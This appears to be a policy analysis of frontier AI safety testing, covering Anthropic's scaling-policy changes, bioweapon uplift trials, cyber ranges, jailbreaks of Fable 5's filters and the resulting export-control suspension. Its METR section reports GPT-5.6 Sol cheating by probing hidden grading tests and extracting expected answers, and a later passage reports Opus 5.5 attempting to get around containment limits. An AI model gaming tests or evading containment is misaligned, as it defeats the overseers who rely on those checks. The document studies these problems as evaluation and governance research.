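The full assessment was a rule-out test, in which Anthropic had to show that a model was safely below each threshold. It had to identify the most likely ways the model could contribute to a catastrophe and test whether the model had the necessary skills. It also had to try as hard as a realistic attacker to draw those skills out, and forecast how much the results might improve before the next round. If Anthropic couldn't make a convincing case, it had to treat the model as having crossed the threshold.

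Anthropic first had to do this in May 2025, with Claude Opus 4. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) set the relevant threshold at the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was far enough below this threshold but had improved on some related tasks. Anthropic therefore decided to launch its next most advanced model under level 3 protections, even if it hadn't established by then that the model needed them.

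One of the main tests was an uplift trial, which the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) summarises. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while other participants could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

According to *Primers • Claude 4*, a set of third-party notes on the system card, the control group scored 25% and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%, each with a margin of 13 percentage points. That is an uplift of about 2.5 times, below Anthropic's acceptable-risk limit of 2.8. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4 gave an uplift of 1.7 times.

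Opus 4 was therefore below the threshold, but the trial was too small to be sure. If both scores were at the ends of their margins, the true uplift could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3. The trial also measured how well people could write a plan, which is easier than carrying one out. Ho and Berg examine the wider question of whether such tests show that a model could help an amateur build a weapon in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*.

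Other evidence pointed towards caution. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Opus 4 did better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on tasks about acquiring viruses and behaved more worryingly in sessions with experts. Some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested before. Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out the need for level 3 for Opus 4, though it could for Sonnet 4, which it released under the ordinary protections.

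The new safeguards for Opus 4 included classifiers that blocked a narrow range of information about biological weapons. Anthropic also paid outside researchers to report general jailbreaks. It protected the model's weights with more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data could leave its systems. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* describes the decision as a precaution that the company might reverse if further tests cleared the model.

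A rule-out test gives clear results while models are obviously too weak to reach the threshold, but it becomes slower and harder to interpret as they approach it. Further tests left Opus 4 in the grey zone that Karnofsky described.

The protection a model gets also depends on what the company includes in each level. Earlier in May, Anthropic had changed its level 3 security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the biological danger came mainly from many people using a jailbroken model, and that few employees could steal the weights. The argument is plausible, but Anthropic narrowed the standard just before it first applied it.

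The same difficulty arose with AI research. Under version 2.2, Anthropic could rule out that a model had reached either of its two thresholds for automated research by showing that it couldn't do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. This no longer works once models can do those tasks. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the first threshold, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. It admitted that this judgement was more subjective than it would have liked. To avoid relying on the judgement alone, it published a separate report on the risk that the model would sabotage the company's work.

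### Google DeepMind's early-warning tests

Google DeepMind tries to detect when a model is approaching a dangerous ability. Its Frontier Safety Framework, first published in May 2024, defines dangerous levels of ability, called Critical Capability Levels. For each one, the company runs early-warning tests with an alert threshold set below that level. It originally aimed to repeat the tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. In 2025, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for one of the cyber levels but not the level itself.

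Google DeepMind's alert gives the developer time to test more often and prepare safeguards while the model is still below the threshold. Under Anthropic's rule, a model that was too close to call had to get the safeguards straight away. The alert is less disruptive if it comes early enough, but a model's abilities could jump past both the alert and the threshold between two rounds of tests. Anthropic's 2023 tests relied on a similar margin, which the company dropped in 2024 because it couldn't confidently predict how large the margin needed to be.

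### Reports on all models together

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic now publishes a risk report on all its publicly deployed models every three to six months, instead of using a fixed increase in compute to decide when new tests are due. The report also covers models used only inside the company if they pose significantly greater risks, including any that carry out fully autonomous research on a large scale.

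This changed both what Anthropic judges and when. Anthropic still tests for separate dangers, including help with chemical or biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research. In the risk report, it combines the results with evidence about the models' behaviour and safeguards, gives an overall level of risk, and explains whether the benefits justify it. It can analyse similar models as a group if it explains why. This version has no separate threshold for hacking, although seven months later OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra its highest rating in that category.

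When Anthropic releases a model between two reports, it publishes an analysis before the next report only if it considers the model "significantly more capable" than those already covered. It doesn't define that phrase numerically. For internal models that meet the conditions for inclusion, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

Anthropic later changed the baseline too:

| Version | What starts a new assessment | Baseline |
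|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | A 4x increase in effective compute, or three months | The previous round of tests |
| 2.0, October 2024 | A 4x increase in effective compute, six months of accumulated improvements, or a decision by the Responsible Scaling Officer | The last fully assessed model |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Three to six months, or release of a "significantly more capable" model | Models in the latest risk report |
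| 3.4, July 2026 | The same | Any model whose main risks Anthropic has publicly analysed |

The baseline in version 3.4 includes models that Anthropic has analysed only in a system card. If Anthropic released models B, C and D from the earlier example, each with its own system card, the baseline could rise with every release, and none of the increases might count as significant. Each model would still get some analysis, and the next risk report would cover all those in public use. But that report could be six months away, and Anthropic decides what counts as significant.

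The company also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals for improving security, safeguards and the behaviour of its models. It calls these public goals rather than hard commitments, and grades its own progress. By April 2026 it had reported meeting two of them, including one to launch a set of ambitious research projects.

The policy requires outside review of a risk report in only one predefined situation, when the report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out so much that readers couldn't judge its conclusions for themselves. Version 3.0 defined a highly capable model as one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. In April, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to request a review in other cases.

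### The dispute over pausing

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release whenever it could not meet its own safety requirements for the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, written that year, called this promise perhaps the most notable part of the policy. Version 3.0 of the policy replaced the promise with narrower commitments that depend on what competitors do.

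Anthropic argues that overall risk depends on every developer, so a pause by one of them may not make the world safer. If a careful company stopped while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic said this had not yet happened but was likely enough to plan for. It now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot promise to follow the industry recommendations by itself.

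The policy still commits Anthropic to delaying a highly capable model in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has a clear lead and cannot yet make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. In the second, all its main competitors can make such an argument and Anthropic has not matched their protections. Neither commitment applies if a competitor with weak safeguards is close behind. The old promise would have required a pause in that case, when the pressure to keep going is strongest.

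Some press coverage focused on this loss. Transformer, an AI policy publication, headlined its article *The end of voluntary pauses*. Anthropic made one of the better arguments against the change in its own 2023 text, where it refused to measure its models against the risk from other companies' models because doing so could start a "race to the bottom". Under version 3.0, Anthropic may use that comparison to justify going ahead, but it must explain its reasoning publicly and get approval from its board and the Trust if the comparison plays a major role.

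The original promise also had an exception that let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state were developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent, but only after consulting governments. Version 3.0 makes the behaviour of ordinary competitors a reason not to pause.

GovAI thinks that, on balance, it is better for a company to be honest about its limits than to leave in place a promise it won't keep, but that the overall effect depends on how Anthropic applies the new policy and how other companies respond. Anthropic has since said that it remains free to pause in other circumstances and, in the July 2026 version, that it would "strongly consider" doing so. The company therefore decides whether to pause, whereas the 2023 promise gave outsiders a rule to hold it to.

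### Grading the written policies

Before version 3.0, independent graders had already found that companies' policies were often too vague for anyone to hold the companies to them. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies for SaferAI, a research organisation, on how they identify, analyse, reduce and govern risk. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

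Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 54%. The gap between this score and the median was largest in governance, at 75% against 20%. Seven companies scored zero for internal audit. Anthropic scored 75% for having a senior officer responsible for risk, against a median of zero.

All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and most scored close to zero on looking for dangers they hadn't already listed. These weaknesses also affect the timing of tests, because a trigger based on known dangers may never go off for a new one. Stelling and colleagues also warn that measuring risk relative to competitors could let standards slip across the industry, which is the main worry about version 3.0.

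The low scores partly reflect a demanding comparison with industries that have managed risk for decades. The graders also checked whether each company had written down a commitment, not how good the commitment was or whether the company kept it. A company that removed a promise it never expected to keep could therefore lose marks that a rival kept by leaving the same promise in place.

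## Claude Opus 5.5 and the cost of one full round of tests

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 for several dangers separately, then made one decision about the whole model and released it on 22 September 2026. It mainly compared Opus 5.5 with Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, released three weeks earlier, on 1 September, which are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, but Anthropic offers Mythos, which blocks less, only to vetted users.

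### What the round included

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports on three dangers under the company's scaling policy: chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, and misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic also tested the model's hacking ability, its answers to harmful requests, and its conduct as an agent. The card compares most of the results with those of an earlier model.

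| Area | Result for Opus 5.5 | Link to earlier models |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Could help make known weapons, but falls short on new ones | Differs only modestly from Mythos 5.1 |
| AI research | Far from replacing Anthropic's researchers | At or slightly above Mythos 5.1 |
| Misalignment | Low risk of catastrophe | Rating comes from the August 2026 risk report |
| Hacking | No sign that it can develop new kinds of attack | At or above Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 on every reported test |
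| Harmful requests | Slightly worse on single requests, mainly about illegal substances | Broadly comparable to Opus 5 |
| Work as an agent | Refused malicious requests least often of the models tested, with production safeguards off | Similar to or better than Opus 5 at resisting instructions hidden in what it reads |

A simple count of the tests would not mean much, because the automated behavioural audit alone puts the model through thousands of simulated scenarios (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5*, 2026). For this release, Anthropic also added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents. Opus 5.5 got the best audit scores of any model so far.

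Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, over 200 pages long, gives a better idea of the mix of methods. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself. In biology, it used human-run evaluations and automated tests, such as designing RNA sequences. It measured hacking with four sets of exercises, and its own staff and outsiders tested the safeguards. It studied behaviour through simulated scenarios, monitoring of internal use, a review of training data and analysis of the model's internal workings. Another 18 groups of tests covered ordinary abilities, from coding to healthcare.

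Anthropic names two outside organisations that tested Opus 5.5 before release, Frontier Design and METR. METR (2026) had 10 business days of access and used five tasks, including a constrained version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR asked whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. It did not check the model against Anthropic's thresholds or assess its alignment.

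### From separate findings to one release

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could stand in for the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic treated Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and released it with the expanded biological safeguards it already used for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

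The case that Opus 5.5 had not reached the CB-2 threshold relied heavily on a comparison with Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 did not improve on several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold. This is a sensible way to save work, but Anthropic had held its judgement on Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty", and any mistake in that judgement could carry over to Opus 5.5. Anthropic had used a similar method in July, when its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 compared that model with Fable 5.

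For AI research, Anthropic looked for a sustained doubling in its pace of development that it could attribute to AI. If work that used to take a year now took six months, for example, it would have to work out how much of the gain came from AI rather than extra staff or computing power. Its internal measures showed no sustained doubling, and it considered outside test results consistent with that.

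The misalignment rating depends on a longer argument, which Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) builds from a series of claims, including that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that known misalignment would probably do little harm. Anthropic had recently raised the rating from very low to low because incidents during hacking evaluations had made the company less certain. Opus 5.5's record audit scores did not bring the rating back down, which seems right because a good score is weak evidence about failures the audit does not cover.

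Anthropic dealt with hacking mainly through restrictions. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026), Anthropic reroutes most cybersecurity tasks to an older model, Opus 4.8. It also temporarily made its filters stricter to guard against jailbreaks, which also blocks more legitimate work.

There is no formula for deciding from these findings whether to release the model. For each of the most serious dangers, Anthropic either had safeguards it considered adequate or judged the remaining risk to be low. Opus 5.5 did worse than Opus 5 on surveillance and influence operations in longer conversations, but Anthropic still released it.

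A whole-model judgement can also consider how the findings interact. The low refusal rate for malicious requests is more worrying in a model that matches or exceeds Mythos 5.1 at hacking, and a reader sees this only by considering both results together. Production safeguards can reduce the danger. Anthropic has added a classifier that screens a coding agent's actions before the agent carries them out, so the safety of the released product depends partly on software outside the model.

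### What developers pay for

It isn't clear that any developer has published the cost of a complete round of tests. The system card for Mythos 5.1 has no section on the subject. OpenAI estimated that only one part of its search for jailbreaks in GPT-6 Astra took 200,000 GPU-hours, which would have cost $600,000 at an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour.

Automated question tests can be very cheap. If a test has 500 questions and the model answers each with 2,000 tokens (fragments of words), it writes a million tokens, which cost $20 at the public price of Opus 5.5. A test in which the model works with tools for hours uses far more tokens, and testers may repeat each task many times to get a reliable result.

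These running costs may also be rising quickly. Gundlach and colleagues estimated in November 2025 that the cost of running benchmarks was growing by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. At those rates, a set of tests that costs $20,000 this year would cost between $60,000 and $360,000 next year, a range too wide to help a developer much in planning a budget.

Labour is the other large expense. Staff have to run expert red-teaming and trials with human participants, build new tests, interpret the results and support outside testers. Other organisations bear some of the cost. METR evaluated Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement, and government testers are publicly funded.

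Testing also takes time. METR's two weeks of access didn't necessarily delay Opus 5.5 by two weeks, since Anthropic could run its own tests in parallel. A test delays a release only if it is still running when everything else is ready, and the slowest tests are usually those that involve people.

### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied whether AI models could help beginners do the kind of laboratory work needed to produce a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 153 people, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off.

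Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory on five tasks that modelled the procedure. They received safety training but no protocols, and had to work out for themselves which materials to use. The core sequence was growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus commonly used as a research tool.

The trial ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025, with 39 sessions of four hours each. The 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions spent at least 17,920 hours there together. That is about nine years of full-time work for one person, not counting the staff who ran the trial and judged the results.

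Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 people without them (6.6%). The risk ratio, which is the first rate divided by the second, was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. This range is consistent with the models cutting the success rate by about three quarters or raising it to more than two and a half times what it was without them. The trial found no significant benefit on the full sequence, but it did not rule one out.

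The interval is wide because so few people finished. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. By a standard approximation, a one-sided test at the 5% level would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%. That is more than three times as many as took part in the trial, which took eight weeks of laboratory work.

Hong and colleagues got a more informative estimate by combining the results of all five tasks after the trial. They estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability of at least some benefit. For those models and users, a modest benefit is therefore likely, and an increase beyond 2.62 times is unlikely.

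The upper end of this interval is just below the limit of 2.8 that Anthropic used in its trial of Claude Opus 4. But that trial scored written plans, whereas this one measured success in the laboratory, so the limit doesn't apply here.

Other results help explain the modest effect. People with the models were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. The models were less useful for assembling DNA, where they often gave incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. A benchmark that scores a model's answers wouldn't detect some of these difficulties, because it doesn't test whether a beginner can get the right answer and act on it.

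Hong and colleagues published the results on 18 February 2026, nearly six months after the last session. By then developers had released newer models, including GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6. The trial is still strong evidence about models from mid-2025, but newer models might not make the same mistakes with DNA sequences, so the results cannot rule out a larger benefit from them.

A developer running its own trial wouldn't have to wait for publication, but the eight weeks of laboratory work are still much longer than the three weeks between Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5. To finish before release, the developer would have to test an early checkpoint, which might be weaker than the final model, or delay the final model's release. A shorter trial would be easier to fit in, but even fewer people would have time to complete the sequence, so the result would be less certain still.

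### Three estimates from one evaluation

More testing doesn't always settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. METR often measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time, expressed as the time a skilled person would need. In June 2026, METR (2026) got three very different estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it treated the model's attempts to cheat:

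| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same software. On one task, its early submissions contained code to reveal information about the hidden grading tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

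Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can understate a model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Discarding such attempts left METR with no data on several long tasks that would have been especially informative.

Running the same tasks more often would make each estimate more precise, but it wouldn't help METR decide which method to use. Fixing the loopholes would help more. Clearer instructions might too, because METR believes the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often models cheat. Either change would mean more work on the test itself and could make new results harder to compare with old ones.

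METR considered none of the three estimates robust, but still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion is plausible, but the test designed to measure this ability contributed little to it.

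The cheating did provide evidence about the model's behaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported the model's fairly open misconduct, since this suggested the company would also detect something worse. But METR warned that if later models misbehaved much less, they might just have learned to avoid detection.

In a containment evaluation, Opus 5.5 tried to get around its limits about 85% less often than Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1, according to Help Net Security. Anthropic said that every attempt was minor and that the model had reported each one itself. The lower count may reflect a real improvement, but by METR's reasoning it can't establish that on its own. METR thinks checking for hidden misbehaviour requires deep access to a developer's internal systems, which outside testers don't get in a traditional pre-release evaluation.

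### When tests stop being useful

A test is saturated when models do so well that it can no longer distinguish a stronger model from a weaker one. In Anthropic's evaluation of simulated covert influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range for one of the company's thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and used simulated people as targets. Three weeks later, it ran an influence campaign evaluation on Opus 5.5, which scored slightly below Mythos 5.1.

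Commentators have raised the same problem with tests of AI research. In *Claude Opus 5*, a review of the July system card, thezvi complained that Anthropic's autonomy tests were "fully saturated" and that it was relying on impressions instead. That is a little harsh, because Anthropic also tracks the pace of its own research and compares models on a capability index, but these measures leave more room for interpretation than a pass mark on a fixed set of tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR in November that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

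Saturation makes the next round of tests more expensive, because cheap tests can no longer show that a model is below a threshold and the developer needs harder tests or more expert time. The developer can instead apply the safeguards as a precaution. This was easy for Opus 5.5 at CB-1 because Anthropic already had the safeguards from earlier models. It is much less attractive for a threshold such as CB-2 if the safeguards would be new, expensive or disruptive to users.

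### Which costs developers can reduce

Developers could spend less on writing tests by sharing them. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes a set of 542 biology prompts written by experts with doctorates. SecureBio ran the test on models from ten developers in October and November. The same prompts test both whether a model refuses dangerous requests and whether it still answers harmless ones.

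Regular testing also detects changes after release. In early November, the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%. A system card published at launch would not show such a change, and checking for one with an automated test costs little.

Developers can share laboratory trials too. Hong and colleagues needed only one control group for models from three developers, but participants could switch between the models, so the trial can't show which model helped most. A trial with a separate group for each developer and one shared control group would show this. With groups of the same size, it would need a third fewer people than three separate trials, because it would have four groups instead of six.

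Shared testing saves less when it covers safeguards, because each developer uses its own filters and monitoring. A jailbreak that fails against one company's model may work against another's. If every developer uses the same test, they can also all miss the same problems.

Developers can also make automated screening cheaper. The Frontier Model Forum suggests running part of a large benchmark first, and the rest only if the first results are close to an area of concern. Experts would still have to check whether a good score reflects a useful ability, because models that outperform experts on biology benchmarks gave beginners only modest help in the laboratory.

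Developers could combine the two approaches by sharing a large laboratory trial every year or so and using automated tests to judge the models released in between. This would cost much less than a trial for each release. But the trial's results would always be for models that were at least a few months old, and the automated tests would have to detect when a new model had improved enough to make those results obsolete.

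## Claude Mythos Preview, Fable 5 and release decided by one capability

Anthropic withheld a whole model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release in April 2026 because it was so good at hacking. Two months later the company released a slightly stronger model to the public as Claude Fable 5, with filters on hacking and biology. Three days after that, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5, and Anthropic shut it off for everyone.

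### A model for selected defenders

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and offered it only to members of Project Glasswing, a group of companies and institutions that defend important software. Anthropic attributed the model's hacking skill to its general ability to understand and change complex software, so it could not easily remove the skill without damaging that ability. The model had already found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure. Glasswing gave defenders time to fix such flaws before attackers had a comparable tool.

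By early June about 200 firms had access, including Apple, Google, Cisco, Nvidia and Microsoft, according to Wingrove and Metz's *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (2026). Everyone else had to wait for better filters, which Anthropic planned to try first on a less risky Opus model. The software developer Simon Willison quoted this plan in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*. He found the security risks credible and thought that giving trusted teams extra time was a reasonable trade-off.

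Anthropic still published a 244-page model card, its first for a model it had not released commercially, as *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes. Outsiders could read about the tests, but only those with access to the model could check the results.

No written threshold seems to have required the decision. Anthropic's scaling policy had no threshold for hacking, though its separate Frontier Compliance Framework has two tiers of cyber risk. A Tier 1 model gives meaningful help with known kinds of attack but needs people to carry out large operations. A Tier 2 model can run whole operations by itself and develop new kinds of attack. In June Anthropic placed Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, in Tier 1 but still restricted it.

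### The 32-step attack

The UK's AI Security Institute puts models in cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with built-in weaknesses, to test whether they can carry out whole attacks. In a range called The Last Ones, a model must complete 32 linked steps, from exploring a company's network to taking full control of it. The institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete them.

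According to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best. It also solved 73% of the institute's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

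The institute later tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, along with other models. It also used Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an industrial control system.

| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first checkpoint tested | 3 of 10 | Not completed |
| Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Not completed |
| Mythos 5, early checkpoints | 6 of 10 | Not completed |

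Ten attempts per checkpoint are too few to measure the improvement on The Last Ones precisely. If both checkpoints of Mythos Preview were equally likely to succeed, Fisher's exact test gives about a 37% chance of a gap at least as large as 3 successes against 6. The first successes on Cooling Tower make a real improvement more likely. The AI Security Institute concluded that notable jumps in capability do not always require a new model. A developer that tests only when it releases a new model could miss such jumps.

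An attacker needs only one success. If each attempt independently succeeds 30% of the time, the chance of at least one success in five is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. At 60%, it is 99%. These figures apply only if the attacker can keep trying after a failure. That is true in the range, which has no active defenders and doesn't penalize the model for actions that would set off security alerts. It is often false outside the range, where an intruder who sets off an alarm might not get a second try.

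The range is also easier than a real attack because the model receives a starting point and an objective. The built-in weaknesses are common ones, such as outdated software, configuration errors and reused credentials. But the institute capped each attempt at 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving as it neared the cap. At the model's list prices of $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, a full attempt would cost between $2,500 and $12,500, so a well-funded attacker could afford to go further.

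A newer range, Doing Life, has some basic defences, including antivirus software on every machine, but still nobody responds to attacks. No model had finished it by June, though the best attempts reached step 21 of 23.

The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. Anthropic worried mainly about the model's ability to find unknown flaws in real software, which it had already seen the model do. The range mostly tests whether a model can link familiar weaknesses into a long attack.

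### One model with two sets of safeguards

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, which has the same weights, to Glasswing partners. In Fable 5, a probe screens the model's internal activity in every exchange and passes anything suspicious to a second AI model, which helps decide whether to block the request. When a request is blocked in Anthropic's apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic reported at launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

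The filters make a large difference to what users can do. Given crashes that an earlier model had found in Firefox, Mythos 5 built a working exploit in 88.4% of attempts (221 of 250), compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. The test left out some of the browser's defences, including its sandbox. Because Fable 5 passes such work to Opus 4.8, its users should get results close to the lower figure unless they defeat the filters.

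Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for a model this capable. A test of the model's hacking ability alone would have produced much the same result in April and in June, so Anthropic must have been judging the model together with its safeguards and its users. It also planned a third combination, giving selected biologists the model with the biology filters off and the cyber filters on.

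By June, Anthropic was restricting its models because of their abilities in biology and chemistry as well as hacking. It was less confident than with earlier models that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. In one harmless exercise, six teams used the model to plan how to protect rice from an engineered disease. Two of the three teams without plant disease specialists produced better plans than all three teams with specialists. Fable 5 therefore also sends most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8.

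The case for a public release depended on whether the filters could withstand attempts to bypass them. An automated attacker got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short hacking tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8. In a public bug bounty, participants made about 100,000 attempts and found two jailbreaks, each for a single task. But the model they attacked was Opus 4.8 with similar filters, and they could neither automate their attacks through the API nor rewind a conversation after a block. Fable 5 itself faced only 2,000 submissions in a private bounty, all unsuccessful.

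The AI Security Institute made more progress, and within hours its testers had a jailbreak that worked on single questions about hacking. After about two more days they could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack, but they couldn't reliably get it to complete a long task. They were still working when Anthropic released the model.

Anthropic expected the filters to withstand several days of continuous attack by experts, but did not claim that they were unbreakable. It relied on monitoring to catch what got through, and began keeping business customers' data for 30 days to help with that monitoring.

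### Why Fable 5 went offline

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department that barred foreign nationals from using either model without a licence. The ban applied even inside the United States and to Anthropic's own staff. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers. The R Street Institute, a think tank, argued that such a rule does not suit a cloud service, where users register with an email address and an American can forward the answers to anyone.

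Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern. According to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then found that less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws, and that even its own Claude Haiku 4.5 could write the exploit code.

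If that is right, the researchers bypassed a filter without reaching anything uniquely dangerous. But this account comes from the company whose product was at stake. Rozenshtein (2026) considered the government's legal authority plausible and the facts unclear in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, but does not name the model or give a date. This is almost certainly the same event, because the service was writing on 9 July, nine days after the controls ended, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known use of US export controls of this kind. The suspension was not based on the executive order that the service was explaining, which was signed on 2 June and set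 up only voluntary reviews.

Commerce relied on export control law instead. Mayer Brown (2026), another law firm, identifies two provisions in the letter. A provision of the Export Control Reform Act authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and one in the Export Administration Regulations lets the department tell a company that particular exports need a licence. Commerce had regularly used such "is-informed" letters to control exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security.

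Critics doubted that these powers covered Fable 5. According to an essay for the Harvard Law Review, the second provision concerns military-intelligence uses in listed countries such as Russia and China, but the order applied to foreign nationals from all countries. Experts cited by the Miami Herald noted that most people use AI models remotely and that export rules do not control remote access.

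In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), members of Congress asked whether Commerce had followed the Act's interagency and public notice process. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, head of the department's export control bureau, later told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one.

Negotiations and a new classifier ended the suspension. On 26 June Commerce cleared Mythos 5 for certain trusted partners but kept the controls on Fable 5. Mythos 5 had weaker safeguards, but presumably the government trusted its users. Meanwhile, Anthropic trained the classifier, which blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The department's testers, at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tried both the old and the new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily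 strong.

Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and customers regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July. In a post quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". In practice, the government had put a released model through an approval process that no developer had to complete before launch.

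A jailbreak report triggered this review by giving the government new evidence about the model's safeguards. Anthropic's scaling policy calls for new assessments after a set time or when a model is significantly more capable. Neither condition applied, because only three days had passed and the model was the same.

### Withholding the model or relying on filters

For the nine weeks between the two launches, the public had no access to a better general-purpose model because of its capability in one field. Anthropic's examples suggest that the loss was substantial. Stripe, a payments company, reported that Fable 5 changed a huge body of code in a day, work that would have taken a team over two months by hand. Anthropic says its protein designers sped up parts of their work about tenfold with Mythos 5. These claims come from the seller and an early customer. The public could also still use Opus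 models, so it lost only the difference between those and the better model.

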